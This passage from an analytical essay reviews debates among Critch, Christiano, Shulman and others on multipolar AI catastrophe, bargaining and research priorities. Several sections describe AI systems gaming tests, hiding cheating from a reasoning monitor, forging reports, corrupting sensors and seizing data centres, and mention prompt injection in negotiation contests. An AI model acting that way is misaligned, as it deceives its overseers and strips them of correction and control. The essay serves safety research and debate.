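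Another commenter rewrote the story to challenge Shulman's argument. In this version the AI systems mostly try to serve their own countries and nobody knowingly takes a huge risk:

1. Leaders hand over most military decisions to AI systems, wrongly believing that the systems are very good at them.
2. The systems make hair-trigger commitments to retaliate. They tell their leaders about these commitments and sincerely persuade them that this is the best strategy and will not end in catastrophe.
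3. Something triggers the commitments. The fighting moves too fast for the leaders to intervene, or they think they would do worse by taking over.
4. Each side remains unsure how determined the other is, and the systems are bad at bargaining, so they fight until humanity is extinct or cannot recover.

Shulman replied that the least plausible part was delegating so completely and irreversibly to such incompetent systems. Bargaining could still fail and destroy both sides, but if AI was powerful enough for countries to let it launch nuclear weapons without human direction, he expected it "to not be awful at forecasting that risk". The advisers should have told their leaders how likely that outcome was.

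The commenter was less sure. Leaders who saw their systems outperform people in many other areas might assume the systems were good at this as well, and competition might make leaders so eager that they didn't check. Governments have trusted overconfident military bureaucracies before. If leaders did judge their systems correctly, it might be because researchers had spent years studying how AI systems behave in conflicts and building simulations to test them. In that case, the research on cooperation would deserve some of the credit.

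Later evidence supports parts of each position. Militaries have delegated some tasks quickly. According to the Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict* (2025), armed forces have used AI for precision targeting in active conflicts, and AI can also play war games and suggest strategies. But choosing targets is still far from deciding whether to start a nuclear war.

In February 2026, Kenneth Payne of King's College London published *AI Arms and Influence*, in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in about 95 percent of the 21 games, and no model surrendered. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a fixed end but escalated sharply when it faced a deadline. The commenter feared this kind of inconsistency. A government that had tested the model only in open-ended crises would have thought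 it cautious. However, the models were playing roles in a fictional crisis, and nobody had asked them for an honest estimate of the risk. Developers have also released much more capable models since.

AI forecasting has improved, as Shulman's reply requires. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute found that the best language model it had tested was less accurate than expert human forecasters, but that models were improving fast enough to catch up in about a year. The institute's questions were about elections, prices and other events with many precedents. Nobody can check a system's record at predicting nuclear wars between AI-run militaries, so leaders would have to judge its competence from its record on other subjects, which is the mistake in the commenter's story.

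An accurate forecast may not be enough either. If an adviser correctly said that automatic retaliation carried a 1 percent chance of accidental war each year, a government might decide every year that the risk was worth taking. Over 50 years, the chance of at least one war would be about 40 percent. Shulman had already conceded that governments might knowingly take risks like this. His reply therefore counters the rewritten story, in which the leaders don't know what they are doing, but not a similar one in which they do.

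The danger might be greatest while AI is changing military power quickly. The essay *AI takeoff and nuclear war* argues that rapid change could lead countries to start a nuclear war by mistake or give them rational reasons to start one. For example, suppose a country expects its rival to be able to disarm it in two years. The rival could promise not to, and both might prefer that promise to a war, but the weaker country could not enforce it once the balance had shifted. Honest advisers would accurately tell the weaker country's leaders how bad their situation was, but fixing it would require something that bound the stronger country in advance, such as a commitment to share power.

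### Two boards and a check-in

A small game makes the difference between honest advice and a binding agreement easier to see. Two companies have automated chief executives, and each board must decide whether to keep its check-ins. The table gives illustrative points for each result, with your board's first.

| | Other board keeps its check-ins | Other board drops them |
|---|---|---|
| Your board keeps its check-ins | 8, 8 | 1, 10 |
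| Your board drops them | 10, 1 | 3, 3 |

If the other board keeps its check-ins, you get 10 points by dropping yours and 8 by keeping them. If it drops them, you get 3 by dropping yours and 1 by keeping them. Each board does better by dropping its check-ins whatever the other does, so both end up with 3 points when they could have had 8. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it matches Critch's description of boards that all wish the others would stop.

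More obedient AI does not help, because a perfectly obedient AI chief executive drops the check-ins when its board tells it to. If each company buys a better AI chief executive that adds 2 points to its results in every case, dropping the check-ins yields 12 points instead of 10, or 5 instead of 3, so the advantage is still 2 points.

An enforceable conditional commitment does help. Suppose either board can sign a contract that says it will keep its check-ins if the other board signs the same contract, and will drop them otherwise. If both sign, each gets 8. If only you sign and the other board drops its check-ins, you drop yours as well and get 3, the same as if you had never signed. So signing costs nothing if the other board refuses and gains 5 points if it agrees. If you think it will sign with probability *p* and otherwise drop its check-ins, your expected result from signing is

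$$8p + 3(1-p) = 3 + 5p$$

and from refusing it is 3. Even a 1 percent chance that the other board will sign is enough to make signing worthwhile.

Real contracts are more expensive. If lawyers and inspectors cost each signatory half a point, signing is worthwhile only if *p* is above 10 percent. Someone must also catch cheats. A board that secretly drops its check-ins after both have signed gains 2 points, so a fine of 10 points would deter it only if inspectors had more than a one in five chance of catching it. Courts may also forbid the contract, and Critch mentioned antitrust law as one reason boards might fail to make such a bargain. A government could require check-ins by law instead, as Shulman expected, and could also bind a third company that didn't want to sign.

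The table leaves out the risk that dropping the check-ins may kill everyone, and Shulman's argument depends on that risk. Suppose each board values its members' survival at 1,000 points, and each company that drops its check-ins adds 5 percentage points to the chance of extinction. A board that drops them then loses 0.05 × 1,000 = 50 points on average and gains only 2. Once an honest adviser has explained this, neither board wants to drop its check-ins, so they don't need a contract.

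Now suppose 1,000 companies each add only 0.01 percentage points of danger, for the same total of 10 percentage points. A board that drops its check-ins loses 0.1 points and still gains 2. Every board can receive the same honest warning, understand it completely and drop its check-ins anyway. Aligned advice can therefore be enough when a few powerful actors make the decision, but not when thousands of companies do. Shulman's argument works by moving the decision from the companies to the governments above them, which is why his exception for small actors is important.

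### Letting aligned AI design the cooperation

If enforceable agreements are the solution, people might not have to invent them. Kosoy summarised Critch's position as saying that every aligned system gives up some capability, and that competition will push companies to give up alignment instead unless their systems can make deals with each other. She thought this had merit but overlooked what an aligned system could do. People could ask their first aligned systems, even ones that were bad at cooperating, to design better ones. The systems would also have a reason to make themselves cooperative if they thought there was even a small chance that their rivals would do the same.

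In the two-board game, signing was worthwhile at any probability above zero, as long as it had no downside. Kosoy said the question needed much more research, but thought it plausible that cooperation would follow from one-to-one alignment. Shulman agreed that smart aligned systems could do the technical work, but thought the more important coordination problems would come earlier, among the humans still developing them.

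Critch accepted that a very well aligned system might immediately rebuild itself to be better for society, because its users would benefit. But he wanted developers to make systems transparent, and visibly fair and beneficial, from the start, rather than build systems that fit badly into society and hope they would rebuild themselves. He expected that without those features, people would fight over what the systems were doing and whose interests they served, which would add to political instability and competition while the systems were supposed to be arranging peace. He thought these features were needed from the beginning to get existential risk below about 3 percent, or 1 percent.

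Whether Critch is right depends on timing. Suppose companies can drop their check-ins within a month of receiving a new system, while the system needs a week to design a good agreement and governments need two years to verify and ratify it. The system's speed at design would hardly matter, and preparing the inspections in advance would save much more time. Trust is also a problem. An American AI system's loyalty to Americans would not give China a good reason to accept a treaty mechanism the system designed. Each side would want its own aligned system to check the design, and each would need some way to confirm that the other was running the system it claimed.

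Kosoy's argument is still a good reason to doubt that the cooperation problem will stay as hard as it is for people today. Advisers that could read a 10,000-page treaty in minutes and look for every loophole would make agreements easier to write. They would make agreements easier to enforce only if leaders gave inspectors access to the factories and data centres.

### What happens when AI agents bargain for different people

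Since 2025, researchers have tested how well AI agents bargain for different principals. In the largest study, *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues held a competition in which people from around the world wrote instructions for AI agents, which then played well over 100,000 negotiations against each other. Warm agents did better on all the main measures, while dominant agents were especially good at claiming a large share for themselves. Some entrants used prompt injection, sending messages designed to trick the other side's model into following hostile instructions. Even a loyal AI treaty negotiator would be dangerous if an opponent could manipulate it this way.

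Anthropic tried something similar with real goods in Project Deal in December 2025. Sixty-nine of its employees each received $100, and Claude agents bought and sold the employees' belongings for them without consulting them about individual deals. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. In parallel runs, some people had a more capable model and others a weaker one. The stronger agents sold items for a few dollars more on average and bought them for a few dollars less, but people with weaker agents rated their deals about as fair as people with stronger agents did.

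The trial shows that agents can quickly find mutually beneficial trades of belongings between strangers without supervision. It also raises a problem for Shulman's first premise, because a country with a weaker adviser might make a series of bad agreements without its leaders or the adviser realising there was anything to warn about.

*Magentic Marketplace* (2025), from Microsoft Research, simulated a market in which agents for 100 customers dealt with agents for 300 businesses. All the models tested strongly favoured the first offer they received, so responding quickly was 10 to 30 times as valuable to a business as making a better offer. In such a market, a company that waited for its board to decide would lose nearly all its business, as Critch's story requires. But this happened because the customers' agents were flawed, and a customer would gain by using an agent that compared offers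 before choosing.

These experiments mostly involved deals that both sides wanted to make. *CoopEval* (Emanuel Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) tested language models in harder cases, using four social dilemmas, including the prisoner's dilemma. When the models played only once, recent ones consistently defected. The researchers then added four arrangements that could make cooperation worthwhile: repeating the game, giving players reputations, letting players hand their decision to a mediator, and letting them sign contracts that paid one player or the other depending on the outcome. Contracts and mediators worked best. Repeating the game worked much less well when players kept meeting new partners.

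That is close to what the two-board game predicts. The models were capable enough to work out that defecting was to their advantage, and to use a binding contract when one was available. But the experimenters supplied the contracts and enforced them automatically, whereas countries and companies have to build the enforcement themselves. The separate agents in *Worse Together* had no such contracts and often did worse than a single coordinator.

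### Whether companies and governments have agreed to slow down

The record of human agreements on AI is the other test of Shulman's fourth premise. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but the leading developers did not pause.

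At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and the Chinese company Zhipu AI, agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below them. The agreement included both American and Chinese companies and covered most of the leading developers. But each company set its own thresholds, and the agreement had no inspectors or penalties.

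Some of the promises weakened under competition. In April 2025 OpenAI said it might adjust its safety requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic had promised in 2023 to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' capabilities. In February 2026 it dropped its promise to pause even if others did not, reasoning that the world might become less safe if careful developers stopped and careless ones carried on. It said it would still consider delaying if it was leading the race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant.

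In the two-board game, a board that keeps its check-ins while the other drops them gets 1 point, and both companies were declining to be that board. OpenAI's policy resembles the conditional contract, since OpenAI keeps its safeguards as long as others keep theirs. But no rival had signed the same terms and nobody could enforce them, so the policy let OpenAI drop its safeguards but gave others little reason to keep theirs. Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that he would support a pause if every other company and country joined it. If other leaders feel the same, the obstacle is that they have no way to bind each other, as Critch argued.

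Governments have agreed on a few narrow points. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. If both countries keep to this, it rules out Critch's first flash war, in which machines retaliate by themselves, but not the second, in which people give the order because a machine gave them false information. Governments have found it harder to agree on broader rules. At the Paris summit in February 2025 the United States and Britain declined to sign a general declaration on AI that China and dozens of other countries supported.

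This record is discouraging, but it tests Shulman's argument only loosely. He was describing leaders whose own trusted advisers tell them they are about to die. Between 2023 and 2026, leaders heard conflicting advice from human experts, many of whom thought the danger was remote or imaginary. The record is better evidence of how well humans coordinate before such advisers exist, which is when Shulman expected the more important problems to arise.

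## Christiano's own failure story, and whether the two accounts differ

Shulman's argument depends on advisers that tell leaders the truth. In *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, Christiano imagined a fairly competent society that never builds such advisers. People notice the early problems, work hard to fix them and sign treaties that seem to work, but machines still end up in control of the world.

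### Judging machines by their results

The story starts with an economic boom in which AI systems run factories, warehouses and building sites, design robots, write code and choose investments. The American defence establishment has no idea what a war would now look like, but its priority is to keep up with China, because falling even a few years behind might make the United States irrelevant.

At first people understand roughly what the machines are doing. Soon they can't tell why one factory design is better than another, so they can no longer train a system by judging its plans. Instead they let it act and then judge the results. An investor checks whether her account balance is rising, and a general checks whether American cities survive the war games.

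Some systems learn to produce results that only look good. A financial adviser puts its client's money into a Ponzi scheme, which pays earlier investors out of later investors' deposits, and the balance looks excellent until the client tries to withdraw it. A factory colludes with its auditors to report a very good quarter when it had no real revenue. In a war game, the defending drones let the enemy take a city as long as they can corrupt the messages from it so that everything seems fine.

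People can correct these faults one at a time. They penalise the adviser heavily if a fraud is discovered, even months later. They train the factory's system on the corrected accounts and watch the city by satellite as well as monitoring its messages. The systems learn to avoid anything that would look suspicious a year later.

But a system can avoid a penalty either by behaving honestly or by hiding what it does. Suppose a fraud earns the adviser 10 points in training but brings a 1,000-point penalty if anyone discovers it. With a 5 percent chance of discovery, the expected penalty is 50 points, so honesty is the better policy. If the adviser becomes skilled enough to cut that chance to 0.5 percent, the expected penalty falls to 5 points, and fraud is again the better policy.

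So people add more checks, auditing the auditors and backing up each camera with a hundred others. When untraceable drones begin to threaten cities with theft and kidnapping, governments introduce rules and surveillance that make someone accountable for each attack. The cities are visibly safe, though hardly anyone understands how the rules work.

AI systems maintain and constantly upgrade these protections. People are healthier, happier and better educated by every measure they have. Many are still frightened. They could shut down the factories, but a country that did so alone would become militarily irrelevant, and its own AI forecasters can show how that would happen.

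Warnings gradually lose their value. Systems trained to look for dangers can always find something frightening. Some auditors always report that all is well, and sceptical ones a problem they can't demonstrate in terms a person could follow. An inspector who takes a factory apart finds huge numbers of components and can't work out what they are for.

In Christiano's story, the machines can forecast any disaster that would show up on a camera, and they prevent it. The disaster that finally happens does not appear in any report. Machines insert security flaws into some sensors and destroy others too quickly for anyone to notice. They seize data centres, replace the training data with data that always shows good news, and stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene. In the comments, Christiano suggested that people would most likely either die as a side effect or survive, happy but powerless,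 on a negligible fraction of the machines' resources.

The story ends worse than Christiano expected reality to, mainly because the people in it have so little time. Their world goes from somewhat strange to explosive change in about three years, while he guessed that the real transition would take between three and 30. He also doubted that a real society would be this competent and unified. In a less competent one, AI systems might commit fraud and theft everywhere until the institutions for correcting them collapsed. The competent version is more useful for this debate because its ending can't be blamed on people failing to check the AI systems.

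In the comments, Wei Dai asked why safety researchers in the story didn't use AI to improve alignment. Christiano replied that they do, and that the machines in the story are products of such methods. Another commenter asked why an inspecting AI wouldn't collect a large reward by exposing the plot. Christiano answered that the machines' plans don't look clearly bad to people even after someone has pointed out every possible catch.

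That is a strong assumption, because a bank examiner who could never have designed a fraud can usually follow it once a colleague shows them the false invoice. The story requires plans so complicated that no such explanation works, perhaps because they depend on tiny machines or interacting programs whose behaviour people can't predict. Christiano called this one of the big ways the story was more pessimistic than his usual view.

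### Every machine, or the whole ecosystem

Critch commented that the story was very close to the kind of future he worried about most, but he couldn't tell whether Christiano meant that each machine was misaligned or that the entire ecosystem was. Christiano replied that "every single machine in the story is misaligned", and that he meant intent alignment, as he nearly always did. Each machine looks for plans whose results people will later judge to be good, and none cares whether people get what they want. He added that this was not a story about helpful machines whose interactions frustrate their efforts to help.

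Critch asked Christiano to name particular machines and give reasons. Critch suspected that alignment researchers were making an unstated assumption about what developers want when they compete. A more specific answer might expose that assumption or lead to a definition of alignment that made sense for many agents.

Christiano's test for misalignment was whether a machine takes actions that it can easily tell its operators would not want. The financial adviser can predict that its client will be unhappy about the Ponzi scheme in a few months. The machines that hack the cameras know that people want to be safe and that the pictures matter only as evidence of safety. The watchdogs are also misaligned by this test, because aligned ones would explain to people how the sensors were likely to be corrupted and recommend policies to prevent it.

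Christiano agreed that many systems take part in these events, perhaps thousands in a factory or a war. But he argued that to hide a fraud, some particular system has to consider many possible financial reports and pick one that will deceive the auditor. Giving that system different motives would prevent the deception, whatever the rest of the economy was like.

The word "outer" in the title added to the confusion. It reflected the assumption that the machines would keep pursuing what people had trained them to pursue, which Christiano considered one of the least realistic parts of the story. A machine might instead care only about the data used to train its own copy, and would then need to seize only its own hardware. Or it might have some unrelated goal and behave well until it had enough power to pursue it. He thought that these versions would usually fail earlier, and that individual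 systems would still be trying to cause the failure.

### What differs between the stories

The table compares Christiano's story with the slower versions of the production web in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*.

| | Production web | Christiano's story |
|---|---|---|
| What each machine is trying to do | Roughly, maximise production in its industry | Make the results look good to the people who judge them |
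| What people know | Boards are worried early, and everyone eventually realises the danger | Many people are uneasy, but the reports stay good to the end |
| How people lose | The companies use up land, water and oxygen | Machines take over the sensors and stop anyone who interferes |
| What would have prevented it | For Critch, an agreement to reduce competition as well as better alignment; for Christiano, alignment alone | Aligned machines, an agreement made in time, wiser institutions or a competent world government |

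Suppose both economies have a gauge that measures the oxygen in the air. In the production web, people watch the reading fall and can't stop the factories. In Christiano's story, the machines treat a falling reading as a failure. For years they keep the reading up by maintaining the oxygen, because that is the easiest way. Once controlling the gauge becomes easier, they do that instead, and the reading stays normal while people suffocate.

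So the two stories describe partly different events. Training the companies in the production web on the oxygen reading would at least delay the ending of Critch's story. In Christiano's story, people have already trained on every measurement they can think of. The stories overlap in the middle, when Critch's companies are still keeping people satisfied and their boards can't tell whether that satisfaction means anything.

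Critch and Christiano also disagree about what would happen if someone replaced all the machines with intent-aligned ones. Christiano thought this would prevent both endings, but Critch thought that boards which failed to bargain could still end up in the production web. They disagree about cause and effect here, so a better word for "aligned" wouldn't settle the question.

### Two failures in each story

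Rohin Shah summarised both stories for the *Alignment Newsletter* in April 2021 and found them quite similar. He thought Critch presented his story mainly as a failure of coordination and Christiano presented his, at least in the title, as a failure of intent alignment, but he saw both failures in both stories. He thought neither story would remain very plausible if people eliminated either failure or made it much less severe.

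Suppose there is a 40 percent chance of a serious alignment failure and an independent 50 percent chance of a serious coordination failure, and that the catastrophe requires both. Its probability is then 0.4 × 0.5, or 20 percent. Halving either chance reduces it to 10 percent, and eliminating either reduces it to zero. The 20 percent therefore can't be meaningfully divided into a share due to alignment and a share due to coordination.

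Christiano's account of his story supports this reading. He wrote that one could blame any of several causes, including the failure to make a deal, and that the story did not single out any of them. When a commenter suggested using AI negotiators to arrange an international halt, he agreed that this was feasible and might be the easiest way to avoid the failure.

Alignment would make the machines safe to use, while an agreement to stop would protect people only as long as it lasted. An agreement with a 2 percent chance of collapsing each year would have about a 45 percent chance of collapsing within 30 years. It would have to last until researchers solved alignment, or else indefinitely. Failures of alignment and coordination are also unlikely to be independent, since honest AI advisers would make agreements easier to reach.

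Critch would probably accept Shah's reading of Christiano's story more readily than Shah's reading of his own, because he did not expect better alignment alone to prevent that one. On Critch's story, Shah sides with Christiano on the main disputed premise.

Before either story appeared, Katja Grace argued in *Misalignment and misuse* (2020) that it can be a mistake to look for one party whose values explain a disaster. People often sort AI disasters into misuse, where the people involved wanted the bad outcome; misalignment, where the AI wanted it and its creators did not; and accident, where nobody in power wanted it.

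Grace's businessman Bob, who knowingly accepts a future run by AI in return for a thriving business, doesn't fit neatly into any of these categories. After several hundred years, the AI systems put all the resources in the universe into a host of successful 21st-century businesses. The outcome required the AI systems' strange values, which looks like misalignment. But it also required Bob's indifference when he chose the system knowing where it might lead, which looks like misuse. The legislators who left the choice to him may have made an accidental mistake.

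Part of the objection to Critch's stories doesn't apply to Bob's case, because Bob gets the success he paid for and other people are harmed, whereas the directors in the production web die. Grace therefore gives a better example than Critch of a catastrophe that an owner might knowingly accept, although it happens over centuries and still involves AI systems with aims of their own.

### Whether constant vigilance could work

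The commenter who had suggested that Critch's approach made most sense if people could stay safe through constant vigilance saw Christiano's story as a counterexample. People in it improve their institutions and monitoring, which works for a while and then fails catastrophically. On this view, the practical difference between the stories is whether vigilance can keep people safe.

Vigilance can work even when there is too much to inspect in full. If 1 percent of factories are secretly making weapons, an inspector who visits 300 factories at random has about a 95 percent chance of visiting at least one that makes weapons, whether the world has a million factories or a billion. But if weapons factories are so hard to understand that the inspector recognises only one in a hundred of those visited, the chance of finding one in 300 visits falls to about 3 percent. More inspectors would help, but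 better understanding would help much more. This is why the comprehension that Critch and Krueger wanted in every kind of delegation matters so much in Christiano's story.

What a system learns from being corrected also matters. In his 2023 talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano described a range of ways a system could get approval it doesn't deserve. In mild cases, it flatters people or writes code that interferes with the tests. In more serious cases, it forges logs or takes over a server to hide its errors. In the most extreme case, AI systems together disempower humanity so that nobody can ever correct the record.

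Christiano didn't expect systems to progress steadily along this range, because people would catch and punish the intermediate steps. A system punished for disabling a server might learn to behave, or it might learn to misbehave only when it could prevent anyone from ever giving it a low score. He said it was unclear which of these a system would learn, but that if the problem was real, experiments would probably give clear evidence of it in advance.

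Some evidence came in March 2025, when Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI described a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks, for example by making the tests pass without doing the work. A second model could often catch the cheating by reading the first model's written reasoning. When the researchers penalised the first model during training for thinking about cheating, it learned to hide its intentions and still cheated frequently.

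This was a small case of the lesson Christiano feared, and it suggests a way to make vigilance last longer. The second model was a good monitor until the researchers used its verdicts for training. People in Christiano's story use every corrected audit and every new camera for training, so they keep no independent check. A government that kept some checks out of training could at least learn whether its systems behaved well on those checks, though capable systems might still guess what the checks were.

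Sam Clarke and Samuel Martin, who classified several failure stories later in 2021, asked how "hackable" alignment would be. If it is very hackable, short-term fixes gradually produce systems that behave well, and vigilance works. If it is not, competent fixes prevent small accidents, but people face the same problem when the machines are more powerful. A society worse at making these fixes might suffer a series of growing disasters and stop AI development in time. But small disasters could also damage trust and institutions, making people less able to respond.

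### How later researchers classified the stories

Clarke and Martin compared seven stories about AI takeover by the speed of change, the number of dominant powers and the kind of misalignment. They classified both Christiano's story and the slower production web as slow, multipolar and caused by outer misalignment. They treated Critch's version 1d separately because it was fast.

Clarke and Martin then distinguished the two stories by degree, comparing the measurements and human feedback that developers use in training to a window through which a system sees the world. In Christiano's story, the window includes people's approval and many sensors. In the production web, it includes little except output, so the companies aren't trying to please anyone. They expected a narrower window to bring the point of no return sooner, cause more or worse accidents along the way, and make it less likely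 that anyone would survive.

By this measure, Critch's companies are more misaligned than Christiano's machines. Critch described them in nearly the opposite way in the comments, where he called the automated chief executive highly aligned with its board. Clarke and Martin assumed that the systems were trained to pursue the companies' stated objective of maximising production. Critch's later account, in which boards gradually give up their meetings, would be harder to fit into their scheme. Clarke and Martin also defined AI takeover as systems with undesirable goals making the most consequential decisions, so their classification would exclude a catastrophe caused entirely by well-intentioned systems.

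A survey that Clarke carried out with Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett shows how little agreement there was about such scenarios. In August 2020 they wrote to 135 researchers at leading AI safety and governance organisations, and 75 replied. The respondents had to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, then divide 100 percent among the possible explanations:

- a single hostile system that quickly becomes powerful enough to dominate the world
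- many systems that learn to seek influence and later fail catastrophically
- systems that pursue easily measured goals instead of what people care about
- a war made worse by AI
- deliberate misuse
- some other scenario

The median probability was between 10 and 12.5 percent for each of the five named scenarios and 20 percent for "other", but respondents disagreed widely. For every scenario, at least one person gave a probability of 70 percent or more, while 89 percent of respondents gave at least two scenarios 10 percent or less. Respondents' median rating of their own confidence was 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

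The survey doesn't show which story researchers preferred, since both appeared after it ended. Christiano's would fit best under easily measured goals, and the production web could go there too, or under "other". Another limitation is that the sample consisted of people at organisations that worked on these risks, and 44 percent of those contacted did not reply. But the results are a good reason not to treat either story as the standard expert view in 2021.

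In November 2022, *Threat Model Literature Review*, by Zac Kenton, Rohin Shah and six other DeepMind researchers, reviewed published accounts of how misaligned AI could cause an existential catastrophe. A companion post, *Clarifying AI X-risk*, sorted such accounts by technical cause and by the path to catastrophe. The causes were flawed training feedback and goals that generalise badly to new situations. The paths were power-seeking by misaligned systems and interactions among many systems.

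Separating cause from path helps here because Christiano mostly argued about the cause and Critch about the path. A single catastrophe could start with badly chosen feedback and unfold through competition among thousands of companies. However, the review covered only risks from misaligned AI, so it could not test Critch's claim that interactions might be fatal even among systems that serve their principals well.

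*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) took up that claim. It argued that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as these came to depend less on human participation, without any AI systems coordinating to seize power. It treated aligning individual systems with their users as insufficient to prevent this, which is closer to Critch's position than to Christiano's.

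## Which research should come first

Someone can believe that one-to-one alignment won't be enough to keep humanity safe and still think it is the best problem to work on. Suppose humanity survives only if people solve both alignment and cooperation, and that the chances are 50 percent for alignment and an independent 80 percent for cooperation. The chance of survival is then 0.5 × 0.8, or 40 percent. A new research team would raise this to 40.8 percent by adding one percentage point to the chance of solving alignment, but only to 40.5 percent by adding one point to the chance of solving cooperation. If so few people worked on cooperation that the team could add three points there, the chance of survival would rise to 41.5 percent, and cooperation would be the better choice.

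### The November 2020 ratings

In his November 2020 post on research areas, Critch gave ten established fields subjective scores out of ten for helpfulness, educational value and neglect. Helpfulness depends on what people will probably do with a field's results, including people who have no interest in existential risk. Educational value is how much a researcher who cares about existential risk would gain from learning the field. Neglect is how far the field's technical progress falls short of what Critch thought necessary, regardless of how much people discuss the field.

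| Field | Helpfulness | Educational value | Neglect in 2020 | Expected neglect in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability (making systems' reasoning understandable) | 8 | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| Accountability (holding people responsible for what systems do) | 8 | 3 | 7 | 5 |
| Computational social choice (algorithms for group decisions) | 7 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Fairness | 6 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Human-robot interaction | 6 | 7 | 4 | 3 |
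| Side-effect minimisation | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Agent foundations (mathematical theory of agents) | 3 | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | 2 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Preference learning | 1 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Robustness to unfamiliar conditions | 1 | 4 | 3 | 1 |

The average helpfulness score is 2 for the three fields with no humans, 4.75 for the four with one human and 7 for the three with several. But Critch's scores did not depend only on how many people or AI systems a field involved. He classed interpretability as single/single but gave it the joint top score because he thought institutions that relied heavily on AI might otherwise become too opaque to cooperate with one another. He gave multi-agent reinforcement learning only 2 because he expected companies to use it mainly to run fleets of fast-moving machines, and feared that machines which cooperated better might exclude people.

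The high scores reflect Critch's theory of how technical research affects politics. A "governance demand" is social or political pressure for AI to have or avoid some effect on society, such as a demand that it be fair. He thought governments rarely require what seems impossible. If the method needed to meet a demand is ten years of research away, a company can plausibly call the demand unreasonable, but this is harder when the method already exists. He therefore wanted computer scientists to anticipate such demands and start working early on ways to meet them.

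Critch was especially concerned about companies' private experiments. A drug company needs certification to make synthetic viruses and must accept outside audits, but in 2020 no comparable rules covered a laboratory building dangerous AI. He hoped that researchers who studied how to make AI products accountable would start to ask for accountability from the companies too.

One commenter, who had worked for a maker of medical equipment, doubted that holding AI developers accountable depended on new technical research. Regulators already require medical equipment makers to document every step of development, and can keep a product off the market if the records are inadequate. Governments could demand the same records from AI developers without any new algorithms. This is a good objection to Critch's case for accountability research, but a weaker one to the case for interpretability research,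 because records can tell an auditor only a limited amount about a system the auditor can't understand.

### Why Critch expected companies to pay for alignment

Critch ranked preference learning and robustness last because he thought companies already had strong reasons to fund them. A company cannot sell a system that breaks whenever conditions change, and advertisers have always wanted to know what people like. He expected companies to use preference learning to model consumers "just well enough to create products they want to use".

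He extended this reasoning to alignment research in general, arguing that progress would bring powerful systems into use sooner and leave governments less time to negotiate treaties about them. He acknowledged that alignment might still help in two ways. It could serve as a metaphor for fitting AI to humanity as a whole, but he thought the metaphor left out the interactions among many people and systems. It could also let people control a powerful AI built to make the world safer, but that seemed to him too close to taking over the world.

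In the comments, Christiano described a more direct benefit. AI systems might become very good at pursuing things that nobody wants, and this would happen less often if developers had more control over what their systems were trying to do. He asked which step of this argument Critch rejected, and suspected that they really disagreed about how large the various risks were. He also opposed plans to take over the world, but pointed out that aligned systems could help people draft agreements without any takeover.

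Nisan, another commenter, argued against Critch from Critch's own theory. If companies released carelessly aligned systems that endangered everyone, better alignment methods would make it easier to demand that they stop. Nisan added that good one-to-one alignment might be necessary for some of the group arrangements Critch wanted, such as an AI mediator that helps two people write a contract within limits set by a third.

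Rohin Shah made a similar argument about the two lowest-rated fields. He wrote that most governance demands will be for some property that is easy to name but hard to define, such as fairness. To meet such a demand, developers must work out which behaviour has the property, train the system to behave that way and make sure it still does so in new situations. The second step needs something very close to preference learning, and the third needs robustness. Shah expected this approach to work within a decade for demands such as preventing language systems from deceiving people into thinking they are human.

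The replies from Nisan and Shah show that it is hard to defend scoring the fields separately, as Critch does. If a regulator demands fair decisions, a definition of fairness is of little use without a way to train systems to follow it. Critch could reply that companies would pay for the training methods anyway, so the disagreement is again about incentives.

Shah largely shared Critch's view of those incentives. They were the main reason he put the chance of an existentially bad failure of intent alignment at only about 10 percent if nobody made a special effort to protect the long-term future. But he was much more optimistic than Critch that ordinary governance would cope. Someone who expects both problems to be fairly small can still reasonably consider alignment the larger one.

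### Where the next researcher should go

The argument resumed in 2021 in the comments on the production web stories. Critch admitted that cheaper alignment would make companies less tempted to cut back on supervision. But he now thought the marginal researcher, meaning the next person to join the field, would do more good by studying how AI-enabled companies and countries could bargain and govern one another. He said he would change his mind if trillion-dollar technology companies stopped trying to make their systems do what the companies want.

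Christiano replied that in Critch's story the companies do try, and fail. He also gave reasons not to leave the problem to them. Few people were working on it in 2021, so each newcomer made a large proportional difference. Because new fields are hard to expand quickly, any heavy investment by companies later would be more productive if people had already developed the ideas and trained others. AI might also advance too fast for anyone to start from nothing.

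Critch mainly wanted newcomers to work on multi/multi delegation, including people who would otherwise work on making AI more capable. He opposed moving existing alignment researchers to it unless it naturally interested them, and said the companies still needed people like Christiano. Christiano had also read the two posts as advice to junior researchers, and hoped the exchange would help them decide.

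They disagreed about what kind of research would improve cooperation. Christiano thought reasonably aligned AI systems would face much the same coordination problems as people do. He therefore expected that improving human institutions, and studying closely how existing ones fail, would be worth more than most work on multi-agent reinforcement learning or computational social choice. He did not think computer scientists were the best people to reform institutions, but he placed great value on making AI better at tasks that help guide society.

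Critch agreed that human coordination mattered but thought Christiano underestimated what technical ideas could contribute. His example was the blockchain, a shared digital record on which people can run "smart contracts", programs that carry out an agreement's terms automatically. He thought blockchains had changed how some people cooperate, though he did not expect them to save the world. The example supports him only partly, because a smart contract can transfer a digital payment but depends on someone reliable to report events such as a company polluting a river.

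His two posts are also somewhat inconsistent here. In 2021 he told Kosoy that he had "promoted" multi-agent reinforcement learning heavily in the earlier post, but that post gave it only 2 out of 10 for helpfulness. It also gave the field 6 for educational value, which partly explains the promotion, and described teaching separately trained agents to cooperate in competitive tasks as a more promising kind of project. A student who joined the field without choosing that kind of project might therefore end up doing work that Critch considered nearly useless for existential safety.

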